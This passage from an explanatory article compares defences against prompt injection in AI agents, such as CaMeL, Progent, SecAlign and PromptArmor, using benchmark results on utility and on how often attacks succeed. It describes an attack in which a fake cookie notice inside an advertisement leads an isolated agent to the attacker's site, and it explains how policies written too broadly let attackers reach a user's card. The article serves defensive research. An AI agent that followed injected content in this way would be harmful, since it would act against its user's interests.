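CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, the same models completed between 10% and 60%. The next table shows the results for GPT-4o, except in the last row, where the defence is itself a model, based on Meta's Llama 3.3:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
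| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, which updates the agent's permissions as it works | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which makes an initial plan but can approve changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions | 55.0% | 9.0% |

Progent often blocked tools that the agent needed later, and the errors accumulated over long tasks. SecAlign kept the most function, but about one attack in eleven succeeded. Better attacks could succeed more often, since Li and colleagues used a well-known attack template that they concede is weak against the newest models.

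CaMeL can still be useful despite its score of zero. Li and colleagues say it has high utility and allows almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo, where by their count only 6 of the 97 tasks need a new plan. They also instructed the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask scored much lower. In a real product, the agent could report the unexpected step and ask whether to continue.

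A system's average score therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Suppose a hypothetical design completes 80% of the tasks it can plan in advance and none of the rest. The same design would score about 75% if 6 of 97 tasks could not be planned in advance, 40% if half of them could not, and zero if none of them could.

Costa and colleagues' percentages imply that about 20 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo depend on what the agent reads, more than three times as many as Li and colleagues counted. The counts differ because Li and colleagues include only tasks for which the agent has to replan. Costa and colleagues include any task in which different data would require different steps, including some that a plan can handle with a condition such as "if there is a meeting request, create an event". Neither figure measures what people ask their agents to do outside a benchmark.

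### Buying back function with computation

Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem even less suited to a fixed plan. They normally check the screen before every click to find the right button and see whether the last click worked, but in CaMeL's design the planning model can't see the screen.

Foerster and colleagues nevertheless adapted CaMeL to this kind of work. Their planning model writes a program with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. As the program runs, a second model looks at the screen and answers fixed questions about it, and its answers determine which branch the interpreter follows. These programs are much longer than CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo:

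| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half the steps in the computer-use plans are fallbacks that go unused in any given attempt. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, CaMeL solved 18.3% within three attempts with a generic prompt and 58.3% with the longer plans. The planning model couldn't see the screen in either case, so the improvement came from better planning, not weaker isolation.

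Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. To get that figure, they allowed five attempts at each of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt per task, the design solved 28.4%. A user would need some way to recognise the successful attempt, and some failed attempts might already have changed her files. The researchers also left out CaMeL's policies on data, because a policy can't determine what a click will do from its position on the screen.

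The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. If each attempt uses about the same number of tokens, five attempts would use more than nine times as many as one ordinary run. FIDES reached similar success rates on a smaller set of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sends the planning model the full history at every step.

These designs recover some of the lost function by using more resources. An agent that can't look at the screen can compensate by preparing for more situations, consulting a second model or trying several plans. Cheaper computation and better planning models make these methods more practical, much as cheaper memory makes Site Isolation easier to accept. These designs are the best evidence for the optimists' view that engineering can shrink the trade-off. They also suggest that CaMeL might do better on AgentDyn with longer plans, since a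 planning model could prepare for a login page or an emailed code.

Extra computation won't help when the user wants the text itself to determine the actions. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, no planning model can list the steps without reading the email. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of designs that separate planning from reading. FIDES can partly solve the problem by having the second model choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) goes further and lets a model that has read untrusted text call tools itself, within the limits set by the labels. Both solutions work only for actions that someone has permitted in advance.

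Separating the models also leaves some attacks possible. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The attack didn't change the agent's plan, which already included a step for closing cookie notices. When the agent followed that step, it clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's code stopped a simple version of the attack but not a more elaborate one.

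### Who writes the policies

Benchmark scores also depend on policies and labels that researchers write for tasks they already know. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL on 90 tasks after the researchers wrote its policies and decided which fields in each tool's output to trust. An ordinary user would need someone else to do this for all her accounts. Foerster and colleagues think the job is too large to do entirely by hand, partly because people differ in what they are willing to share. They suggest a specially trained model could help, but it could also get the policies wrong.

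The same defence can perform very differently on another set of tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defences on newly written cases. CaMeL let the fewest attacks succeed, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injected instructions, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of tasks. Given these results, many people would choose PromptArmor for everyday errands, although its protection depends on a model recognising each attack.

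None of these tests measures how often policies would be wrong in ordinary use. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his review assumes an honest policy author and doesn't deal with mistakes in the policy. In the flight example, someone has to write the exception that removes the mail's label from the amount due. If the exception is too narrow, the agent can't pay the fare difference, and if it is too broad, an attacker could again reach the user's card through her mail.
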